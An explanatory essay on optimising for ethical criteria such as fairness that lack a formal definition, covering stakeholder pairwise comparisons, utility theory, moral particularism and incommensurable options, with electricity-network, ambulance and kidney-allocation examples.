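# Optimising for ethical criteria that cannot be formally specified, using stakeholders' preferences

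## The problem, the terms and a small example

Engineers who plan an electricity network sometimes need a fair plan for where to install small generators and batteries. They can simulate what each plan would cost and how steady the voltage would be, but they can't calculate its fairness in the same way because there is no agreed formula for fairness. Hospitals that allocate donor organs have the same problem, as do designers who decide how much risk a machine may impose on bystanders. One approach, drawn from economics and computer science, is to ask the people concerned which of two plans is better, use each person's answers to estimate a score for every plan, combine the scores across people, and search for the plan with the highest combined score.

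There are many formulas for fairness. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on local electricity networks and finds that fairness "remains inconsistently defined". It sorts the definitions into five families: equal shares, shares in proportion to demand or capacity, shares according to contribution, a negotiated balance between equality and efficiency, and rules that switch from one aim to another at a threshold. These can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose two households can produce 10 and 2 kilowatts of solar power, and the network operator must cut the total by 3 kilowatts. An engineer can defend either an equal or a proportional cut as fair. An equal cut takes 1.5 kilowatts from each household, so the small one loses three quarters of its output. A proportional cut takes a quarter of each household's output,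 which is 2.5 kilowatts from the large one and 0.5 from the small one.

### The terms

A *criterion* is the ethical standard that an option has to meet, whether or not anyone can define it. The criterion here is fairness. A *formal specification* is a definition written in advance that settles, without further judgment, how well any option meets the criterion. Fairness is harder to specify formally than cost. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that modellers can normally write down an objective for efficiency or cost, but that it is "not obvious how to express fairness in mathematical form".

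A *metric* is a quantity that someone can measure or simulate and that bears on the criterion. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study from which the generator case comes, used four: how even the voltage is across the network, the total cost, how well the plan serves rural and neglected areas, and how well the network holds up under faults. It named the voltage metric "Fairness", which overstates what the metric measures, because poor districts could still pay more than rich ones in a network with perfectly even voltage. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* raises a similar worry about cost, that a cheap plan may leave disadvantaged neighbourhoods more exposed to outages.

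A *stakeholder* is a person who is affected by the decision or has a right to a say in it, and whose judgment the planners seek. Stakeholders can look at the same metrics and disagree. In *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a plain-language companion to the generator study, a community advocate cares most about voltage in low-income areas, a grid engineer about faults and a budget office about cost. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting these judgments from people. Its most common form is the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person sees two options and says which is better.

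A *score* is a number that represents how well an option meets the criterion. Economists call the rule that assigns these numbers a utility function. *Optimisation* is the search for the option with the highest score. The options are often *policies*, which are rules for how a system decides each case, such as which ambulance answers which call. Nobody has defined the criterion itself, so the score is a *proxy*, something measurable or learned that is optimised in its place.

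### Outcomes first, judgments second

Most work in this area splits the problem into two steps. A simulator or an expert first predicts the outcome of each option x as a list of metrics y. A stakeholder then judges that outcome, which gives it a score z. This split greatly reduces the number of questions stakeholders have to answer. In the larger of the two networks that Parashar and colleagues tested, a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions about sites and 20 settings for the equipment. Residents are unlikely to have opinions about these 40 values, but many could compare two plans by cost, reliability and service to rural areas.

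The method also relies on assumptions, which Parashar and colleagues state. The planners must know every relevant metric beforehand, and each stakeholder must answer sincerely, using a standard that doesn't change. The first assumption is strong because two plans with identical metrics must receive identical scores. If one of them breaks a promise to a village and no metric records promises, the method treats the plans as equally good.

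Some ethical demands are not part of the score. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety rules impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain open within those limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must obey airspace rules whatever anybody prefers, but reasonable people disagree about how much it may disturb wildlife to get better data. Engineers can treat the airspace rules as constraints that eliminate options before the search begins, and use stakeholders' judgments to choose among the rest.

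### Three ambulance policies

In a smaller example, a health service must choose one of three policies for stationing its ambulances. Policy A keeps most of them in the towns, C spreads them across the countryside, and B is between the two.

| Policy | Lives saved a year | Remote calls reached in time | Both metrics rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | (1, 0) |
| B | 90 | 74% | (0.5, 0.6) |
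| C | 80 | 90% | (0, 1) |

The figures are invented, but ambulance planners know the conflict well. *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* (van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues, 2019) weighs backup vehicles for busy towns in the Vestfold region against a single vehicle within reach of quiet rural areas. *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) compares two models for choosing among 21 airfields. One model maximised the share of demand that a helicopter could reach within a set time. The other also took account of how long everyone beyond that limit would wait. The two models gave different sites in seven of eighteen set-ups, and in one of these the coverage-only model's choice of second base left the whole east of the country largely uncovered. Most research does not make this comparison. *Modeling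 IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 183 publications and found that response time was still the main measure, with models of equity much less prominent.

Network engineers use the term "price of fairness" for the share of total benefit lost by choosing a fairer option over the most efficient one. It equals (U − F)/U, where U is the total benefit of the most efficient option and F is that of the fairer one. If the benefit is the number of lives saved, the price of fairness is 10% for B and 20% for C. It is up to the stakeholders to decide whether better service to remote homes is worth either loss.

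### A ranking is enough

A search program can find the best policy without a definition of fairness, but it needs a comparison of any two policies showing which is better. These comparisons must form a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two policies, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is *transitive* if, whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as A.

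A sensible-looking rule can violate transitivity. In one test, Parashar and colleagues told their judge, a language model standing in for a stakeholder, to prefer the plan that better serves neglected areas, unless the two plans were within 0.5 of each other on that metric, in which case it should prefer the cheaper one. If plans P, Q and R have service scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 and costs of 30, 20 and 10, then Q beats P because it is cheaper and nearly as good. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because their service scores differ by 0.8. A program that always moves to the preferred plan would cycle through the three plans forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the human equivalent, the "money pump", in which a person with circular preferences trades P for Q, Q for R, and then R plus a small fee for P, ending up with the original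 plan and less money. Completeness is also open to doubt, because a person may consider one option neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

When both properties hold and the number of options is finite, the ranking can always be written as numbers, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. Each option's score is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. A resident who ranks B first, C next and A last gives B a 3, C a 2 and A a 1, without having to say what fairness is. Transitivity guarantees that a better option never gets a lower score. No score can reproduce a ranking that has gaps or cycles, because any two numbers can be compared and their order never runs in a circle.

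Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, apply this idea to the search itself. They assume no underlying score, only a way to find out which of two points is preferable. To show why the choice of score is arbitrary, they draw three different functions on a plane: a smooth-sided cone, a surface that flattens as it rises, and a surface with a sudden jump. All three rank points by distance from the centre, so any method that uses only comparisons takes the same path on each.

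*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) proves that comparisons are nearly as efficient as exact scores for smooth convex problems, roughly those shaped like a single bowl. Multiplying every score by ten changes no comparison, so comparisons cannot show how steep a slope is, but they can show which direction is steepest. The paper's method uses that direction, along with searches along lines and across planes. With d adjustable quantities and a required accuracy K, it needs on the order of d√K comparisons, which matches the count for exact scores up to logarithmic factors when K is between 32 and d². The proof does not cover ethical problems that are not bowl-shaped. The number of comparisons is also a practical problem, because with 40 quantities and an accuracy of 100, d√K is already 400, and few stakeholders would answer that many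 questions. This is a reason to learn a score from fewer answers and search with that score instead.

### What the numbers mean

Numbers that record only a ranking are *ordinal*. The resident's scores of 3, 2 and 1 for B, C and A could equally be 10, 2 and 1, but the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new dispatch system is equally likely to turn out like B or like A, and the alternative is C for certain. With the original scores, the new system averages 2, the same as C. If B's score is 10, the average rises to 5.5, which is better than C. If B's score is 2.5, the average falls to 1.75, which is worse. All three sets of scores rank the policies in the same order, so ordinal scores cannot determine which option to choose.

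Asking about gambles fixes this. We set the resident's score for B at 1 and for A at 0, then offer a choice between C for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and A otherwise. If the resident is indifferent when p is 3/4, C scores 0.75. The step from A to C is then worth three times the step from C to B. Scores whose differences can be compared in this way are called *cardinal*.

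John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such scores exist if the person's ranking of gambles meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, if C lies between A and B, some lottery over A and B is as good as C. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two gambles never reverses their order. A person who meets all four conditions ranks gambles by their average score, and the scores are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. People often break independence. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people turn down a chance at a larger prize when the alternative is certain, but accept the same extra risk for the larger prize when neither option is certain.

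Even cardinal scores don't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have identical scores even if one finds the worst option a torment and the other finds it only disappointing.

### Putting a weight on lives

With three policies, a resident can simply rank them. A real service may face thousands, and planners then want a formula that scores any policy from its metrics. The simplest adds the metrics up, each multiplied by a *weight* that says how much it counts. Rescale both metrics so that the worst value among the three policies is 0 and the best is 1, put weight w on lives and 1 − w on remote calls, and the scores are:

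- A = w
- B = 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w
- C = 1 − w

B is best when w is between 4/9 (about 0.444) and 6/11 (about 0.545). C is best below that range, and A is best above it.

The range is easier to interpret in the original units. Moving from A to B gives up 10 lives a year for 24 percentage points of remote coverage, or 2.4 points per life. Moving from B to C gains only 1.6 points per life. So B suits anyone who would give up one life a year for 2.4 extra points of coverage but not for 1.6. Choosing a weight between 0 and 1 is the same decision, but it is much more uncomfortable when stated in terms of lives and coverage.

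The meaning of the weight w depends on how the metrics are scaled. If we add a clearly inferior fourth policy that saves 60 lives and reaches 50% of remote calls, the range of lives saved doubles. B's rescaled metrics become (0.75, 0.6) and C's become (0.5, 1). At w = 0.5 the winner then changes from B to C, although nobody's values have changed. Adding the weighted metrics also restricts which policies can win. If B had reached 68% of remote calls instead of 74%, no value of w would have put it first, yet a resident could still sensibly prefer this compromise to either extreme.

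Someone has to choose the weight w. In the Icelandic study, Gunnarsson and colleagues chose it themselves. To emphasise fairness, they gave coverage a weight of 1 and the waiting times of those left uncovered a weight of 1000. The two quantities are in different units, so this does not mean that fairness counted a thousand times as much. Asking stakeholders is an attempt to get w from the people the result will affect.

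Whether that attempt succeeds depends on several assumptions behind the arithmetic. Planners must be able to obtain a person's ranking from the questions they can ask, the answers must be the same next month, and the person must have a complete ranking to report. Suppose a town resident's answers imply w = 0.7 and a remote farmer's imply w = 0.3. The resident wants A and the farmer wants C. Averaging the weights gives 0.5 and selects B, which is neither one's first choice. Averaging is one *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into a single ranking, score or choice. Other rules can give different results, so success also depends on whether there is a good reason to use one rule rather than another, and whether the resulting policy is fair, even if the residents and farmers all accept both the rule and its result.

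## Why some ethical criteria resist definition

A resident who can rank ambulance policies might be unable to define fairness for any of several reasons, and the reason affects how far planners can trust a score built from the resident's answers. The sentence "fairness cannot be specified" can mean at least four things.

One explanation is that people know the criterion but can't put it into words. Most speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and fairness may be similar. If so, planners need to measure a standard that people already use, and a score learned from people's answers to enough good questions should come close to it.

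A stronger claim is that there is no limit to the contextual details that can change the right answer, so any rule, however long, will be wrong in some cases. A learned score might still work well on cases like those the resident has judged, but planners would have no guarantee that it works on others and would need a way to notice exceptions.

The problem may instead be that people disagree about what fairness is, and so have too many definitions. An engineer can write one formula for an equal cut in solar output and another for a proportional cut. A score can accurately follow one party's standard, but the choice of whom to ask largely determines the result.

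Finally, there may be no fact to specify, because people's willingness to give an answer about fairness may be all that makes it correct. If so, a score could be wrong about what people will say but not about fairness itself, and more data would not make it more accurate about fairness.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same word. Fairness, for example, might have cases that everybody recognises, others that people dispute, and a few with no answer.

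### Rules and their exceptions

The best-known case for unlimited dependence on context is in the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell thinks no adult's moral outlook, including a kind person's understanding of kindness, fits into a set of principles from which the person could deduce what to do once they knew the facts. Aristotle held that ethical generalisations are true only for the most part, and McDowell adds that, however subtle the code, cases will turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person need not have changed their mind, because the rules never captured their outlook.

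McDowell offers little direct evidence for this, and says it should be plain to "an unprejudiced eye". He mostly argues against one reason for doubting it, the belief that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and sees nothing different about the later steps. Everything up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's, so no finite stretch of behaviour shows which rule a person has in mind. According to McDowell, people continue in the same way as each other because they share a way of life, and with it a sense of which things are alike.

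In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) apply the point to computers. They argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so programmers can't rule out misreading by adding more rules. Their example comes from American football, where players once linked arms in a V around the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", and the rules had never mentioned skill or flair, but the sport's authorities outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull.

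The example shows that rules serve purposes they don't state. It is weaker evidence that nobody could ever write adequate rules for ethics. Wittgenstein's point applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, yet calculators add 2 reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that if the argument works, it works wherever people apply concepts, so ethics is not a special case. People may therefore judge fairness consistently without following a rule, but a rule might still fit their judgments. When a computer calculates a score, people do much of the interpretation beforehand. For instance, someone has to decide whether an ambulance has "reached" a remote call if it stops at the farm gate and the patient is across a flooded field.

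Two other arguments in McDowell's essay pose a bigger problem for scores that add up weighted metrics. He argues that nobody can master one virtue in isolation. Kindness usually means attending to people's feelings, but a kind person also has to see when it is right to upset one person because of another's rights. If he is right, planners can't learn a kindness score and a fairness score separately and then add them. He also argues that some reasons "silence" others, so that the others don't count at all. When a courageous person stands firm out of duty, the danger is no reason to run, rather than a reason that the duty outweighs. A weighted sum can't represent this, because each metric counts in every case. Someone may think that saving money matters in general but counts for nothing when it would leave a village without an ambulance. Planners can turn that particular exception into a constraint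 if they think of it beforehand.

McDowell concludes that nobody can rank *concerns* by importance in advance for every situation. A person can still rank the *options* in a particular situation, and a search program needs only that ranking. For example, someone who skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend sees that the friend's trouble is what matters that evening, without believing that friends always come before parties.

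### Reasons that change sides

McDowell's essay helped to inspire *particularism*, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on principles. Its opponents are called *generalists*. Jonathan Dancy, particularism's most prominent defender, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. The core of the view is the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it when the point is to protest against an unjust law. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but Dancy thinks that this gives no reason to do it if the person is a torturer at work.

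The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in the same direction, although others can outweigh them. Using a score with one fixed positive weight per metric requires a similar assumption, and also that the size of the contribution never varies. If Dancy is right about fairness, no value of w is correct in every situation, even for one resident with settled views.

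Generalists can fairly reply that a fixed formula can describe reasons whose effect varies. Let p be 1 if an act keeps a promise and 0 if it doesn't, and let d be 1 if somebody extracted the promise by force and 0 otherwise. The score p(1 − d) is then 1 for keeping a free promise and 0 for keeping a forced one. Holism therefore counts against simple weighted sums but doesn't rule out more complicated scores.

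Dancy answers that the list of conditions has no obvious end. The promise must be made freely, what it promises must not be immoral, and so on. He also objects that a condition such as the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep the promise, so the completed formula would guarantee that a reason is present without being one. This second objection matters to a philosopher who wants to explain why an act is right, but a search program needs only correct verdicts, so the obstacle for optimisation is the length of the list. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations, and 40 conditions give about 1.1 trillion.

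In one sense a complete specification must exist. Most philosophers on both sides accept *supervenience*, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In principle, a table could therefore list every possible situation with its correct verdict. Both sides agree that this table would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing, but a computer could use it if anyone could produce it. However, each entry would have to describe a whole situation, while planners have only a few metrics, which may omit something that changes the verdict, such as the broken promise to a village.

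### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call concepts such as "fair", "cruel" and "brave" *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. *Thin* concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate but describe very little. A metric can record only the descriptive side of a thick concept, which is one reason engineers overstated what their measure of even voltage captured when they named it "Fairness".

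McDowell argued in a later essay that there may be no way to pick out, in purely descriptive terms, exactly the things a moral word covers. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) illustrates it with filial piety. He writes that people in China would consider it pious for an elderly man to dress in bright costumes and dance for his aged parents. An outsider could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they are pious or what else would count as pious.

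This shows that people need to grasp the point of a concept to use it well. Whether shapelessness rules out a learned score depends on how strong the shapelessness is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weaker thesis is that no descriptive pattern is part of the *meaning* of "fair". Someone who knew which acts were fair might still find a pattern in them, as a learning program might. Only the stronger thesis, that fair acts have no descriptive pattern at all, would rule this out, and reflecting on the meanings of words can't establish it. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen doubts the starting assumption that the meaning of such words includes an evaluation. He argues that a word like "lewd" describes something as sexually explicit, and that listeners infer disapproval because they know what sort of people use the word.

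### Disputes that outlast the facts

People who share a way of life and agree on every measurement can still disagree about what is fair. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) offers an explanation. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera know what would settle the matter, but they may not agree on what would settle whether it is a work of art. Gallie imagines a sport in which teams have different styles of play and nobody keeps an official score. Each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions, and each group values a different part of the game.

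Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, explains Gallie's conditions for such concepts to medical teachers, who have similar disputes about "competence" and "professionalism". The concept must name something people value, have several parts that reasonable people weight differently, and stay open to revision. The disputants must trace their versions back to a shared example and know that others reject their use. On this account disagreement is part of the concept, so sharper definitions and better data won't remove it. Critics reply that a shared example might be enough to settle the dispute, and that without one the parties may be talking about different things. On either view, planners still have to make a single decision using several standards.

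Fairness in the solar example fits Gallie's description well. A better questionnaire would measure support for the equal and proportional cuts more precisely, but it would not determine which is fairer.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in 1972, between a concept and a conception. He imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he has never considered, and he would give up an example if one of them convinced him it was mistaken. He has asked them to follow the concept of fairness, and his own conception is only his current best account of it. A score learned from his examples would reproduce his conception, including its mistakes. To respect his instruction, the score's designers would have to let him revise his examples after hearing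 arguments.

### The pattern argument

The main reply to particularism is *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000). It begins with the way our moral judgments change as we learn new descriptive facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Later we discover that many more people died as a result, and return to our first view.

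In Tsu's account, Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that people learn a moral word from a limited number of examples yet apply it to new cases, which they could hardly do if the cases had nothing in common. The best explanation, they argue, is that the cases share a pattern that learners pick up, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it. If so, fairness would not be shapeless, even though it would be hard to put into words.

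The pattern can be made up of several features, even if there is no single feature that every case shares. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to share only overlapping similarities. For example, chess and bridge have opponents, and bridge and patience use cards. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that "has opponents or uses cards" is itself a pattern, though an untidy one, that covers all three games.

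Tsu collects four answers to this on the particularists' behalf. Jay Garfield argued that people can only learn a pattern if it is short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern for games or for right action. This is not a strong objection, because people recognise faces, and trained computer models recognise objects in photographs, without anyone being able to write down a short rule for doing so.

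Two other answers come from research on how people use concepts. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples rather than look for a feature all birds share. In John Horty's account, people rely on defaults, such as "birds fly", which they drop when they learn that the bird is a penguin. Either theory would explain how people can master a word without detecting a common feature. But programmers can write code that measures similarity to a typical case or applies defaults with exceptions, so even if these theories are right about moral words, they give no reason to think a computer could not learn to imitate people's moral judgments.

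The fourth answer, which Tsu builds from McDowell's work, is the most serious. It is that the acts people call fair may look alike only to those who share certain interests and reactions, so the pattern comes from the people judging. McDowell adds that the generalist's explanation of learning is no easier to believe than his own, because it has to explain how a pupil guesses a universal formula from a few examples that never state it. He thinks it simpler to say that, given a common human nature and shared ways of living, a few examples can train a person's sense of which situations are alike.

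If McDowell is right, planners can still ask people for their judgments, because the pattern lies in those judgments. But they would have less reason to expect a score learned in one community to suit another, or a computer given only a few metrics to group cases as the residents would. McDowell claims only that the acts *need not* share a pattern of their own, however, and Tsu acknowledges that he has not proved shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not identified the pattern they think must exist.

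### From learnable to optimisable

Suppose there is a pattern that a computer can learn from people's answers. The trained model would be a formal object, a fixed set of numbers and operations that gives a score to any option described in its terms. Planners who could not define fairness would then have a candidate definition. It may be a good one if people's only problem was finding the words. But if McDowell is right that every code fails somewhere, a code learned by a computer will too.

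Particularists can also say that a pattern in past answers need not continue, and the ambulance example shows how easily one can break. A resident puts policy B first and ranks A and C equally. A weighted sum with w = 0.5 fits these answers, giving B 0.55 and the other two 0.5 each. A rule that scores each policy by the worse of its two rescaled metrics also fits, giving B 0.5 and the others 0. A planner then proposes policy D, which saves 98 lives a year and reaches 62% of remote calls, giving it rescaled metrics of (0.9, 0.3).

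| Policy | Rescaled metrics | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Worse metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.3 |

The weighted sum ranks D first and the other rule ranks it below B, although both rules fit every comparison the resident had made. The planner can ask about D, but many rules will fit the new answer too and still rank a fifth policy differently. The pupil who adds 2 is an example of the same problem. Anyone who draws a curve through data faces it too, and manages by assuming that the world is fairly regular. Particularists doubt that ethics is. In Dancy's entry, experience of a past case shows that a feature *might well* matter in the next one, but not that it must. A fixed score automatically gives the feature its old weight in each new case. A model that reports its uncertainty and sends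 unfamiliar cases back to people comes closer to what Dancy recommends.

How much this matters depends on the size of the problem. McDowell was writing about the whole of human life, whereas a health service has one region, a limited budget and a known fleet. Plans for the larger generator network also differ in fairly predictable ways, although there are 1,048,576 combinations of sites alone. The hypothesis that there is a regular pattern across those plans is far more modest than the hypothesis that all of ethics can be codified. Particularists can fairly answer that somebody still has to notice when circumstances change. If the only bridge to a valley closes, for example, the score won't reflect the closure unless one of its metrics records the bridge.

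Even a perfectly learned criterion can be hard to optimise. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains why with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount of taste, the best salad contains every ingredient with a positive value, and a customer can find it by checking each ingredient once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious separately and horrible together. If the taste of any combination can differ unpredictably from that of its ingredients, the customer must consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one a second.

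Holism about reasons makes ethics resemble the second kind of salad. Suppose that only single ingredients and pairs affect the taste. The customer can then describe the taste of every salad with 465 numbers, 30 for the ingredients and 435 for the pairs, so the pattern is quite learnable. Yet computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds the best salad in every such problem as the number of ingredients grows. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in most of the ethical problems he analyses and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, but a health service can settle for a policy that is clearly better than its present one, and search programs often find such policies without examining every option.

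Another objection would remain even if the learning and the search were both perfect. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam lets him die, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly, because the dilemma was his and he can't hand over responsibility for it as he could a calculation or a car repair. The objection has less force against a regional ambulance policy. Officials make that decision on behalf of others and should not base it on their own relationships, so a shared score is less out of place, though they would still have to answer for adopting it.

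## When two options cannot be ranked

A score ranks every pair of ambulance policies, even a pair that residents can't rank. Policy A saves 100 lives a year and reaches half of remote calls in time, while policy C saves 80 and reaches 90%. A resident may think hard about these figures, find neither policy better, and still deny that they are equally good. If the resident is right, part of the score's ranking comes from the method and not from anyone's judgment.

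### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example in 1986. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Perhaps the two careers are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out an argument against this, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument:

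1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other.

Options are *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. To test for this in the ambulance example, let A+ be a version of A that saves 101 lives with the same coverage. A+ is better than A, but a resident who was torn between A and C will probably stay torn between A+ and C. Giving A and C the same score would misrepresent this resident's preferences, because any higher score for A+ would rank it above C.

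Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Many people would be offended by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and on Raz's view only people who regard companionship and money as incommensurable are capable of companionship. A resident might refuse to say how many points of coverage a life is worth for a similar reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The health service also has to adopt some policy, even if its residents refuse to make the comparison.

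### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

The argument relies on how the careers seem, but one may really be better even if nobody can tell which. This is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how they will turn out. But the resident has the forecasts for both policies, so any ignorance must be about how much each metric ought to count.

Another explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) contrasts this with Raz's view. Raz holds that the statements "the legal career is better", "the legal career is worse" and "the two are equal" are all false. On the vagueness view, which the philosopher John Broome defends, none of them is definitely true or definitely false.

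Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* uses the idea of a *sharpening*, an exact meaning that could replace a vague one, such as a precise number of hairs for "bald". A vague statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. In the ambulance example, each exact value of the weight w on lives can be a sharpening of "better". Suppose the acceptable values run from 0.4 to 0.6. A beats C only when w is above 0.5, and A+ beats C only when w is above about 0.488, so both comparisons are indefinite. But A+ beats A at every weight. The vagueness view therefore accounts for everything the resident said.

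Broome once relied on a "collapsing principle", which holds that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who as a traveller prefers large countries to others and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, but that could be true only if France were definitely large. The vagueness view can survive without the principle, as Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

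Broome also cites as evidence the way such comparisons change by degrees. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. As the chance of reaching Britain improves, the case for leaving gradually strengthens. Vagueness explains this, because each improvement makes leaving better on more sharpenings. If there were a range of chances in which it was simply false that either choice was better, improvements within that range would seem to make no difference. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

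Chang agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small drop in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. She concludes that the two artists are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her reasoning resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so a sceptic can doubt that comparability carries through the whole series.

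What planners can learn by asking more questions depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the resident is ignorant, better questions could narrow the range of weights to a single value. If "better" is vague, questions can locate the range, but there is no exact weight within it to find. If the policies are on a par, the range itself is the answer. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par, roughly, when it is reasonable to prefer either one.

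### People who would rather flip a coin

Surveys show that people often decline to choose when given that option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, giving each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Over 15 questions, the first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). On one question, 35 of the 62 chose the coin, although 54 of the 60 who had to pick chose the same patient. A planner who saw only the forced answers to that question would have recorded a 90% majority and missed that most people would rather not choose.

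Analysts commonly leave undecided answers out or count them as half a vote for each side. Neither method matched the results from the group that had to choose, where 17% of votes went to the less popular patient. In the group that could flip a coin, leaving out the coin flips gives 11%, and splitting them evenly gives 23%. The people who wanted the coin therefore seem to have had a leaning, though a weaker one than everyone else's.

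People may choose to flip a coin between two options for reasons other than incommensurability. When two patients differed only by one drink a week, nearly everyone who had to choose picked the lighter drinker, but most people chose a coin flip when they could. The heavier drinker had no offsetting advantage, so the comparison wasn't hard. Those who chose the coin flip may have thought that one drink shouldn't decide who lives.

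McElfresh and colleagues then gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each and tested five explanations for the coin flips, each written as a formula. Of the 106 people who flipped at least once, 29 were best fitted by the formula in which people flip when the patients' scores are nearly equal, and 22 by the one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims. The formula for conflict between attributes, which is the closest of the five to incommensurability, was the best fit for nobody. That formula is crude, though, because it uses only the attribute on which a patient compares worst and ignores the size of any advantages. A more direct test would be to strengthen one patient's claim slightly and check whether people still flip the coin.

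### Judges that always decide

Language models sometimes stand in for stakeholders, as one did in the generator study. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 14 of the kidney questions to models from 2024 and 2025, with 60 runs per model. The models hardly ever chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

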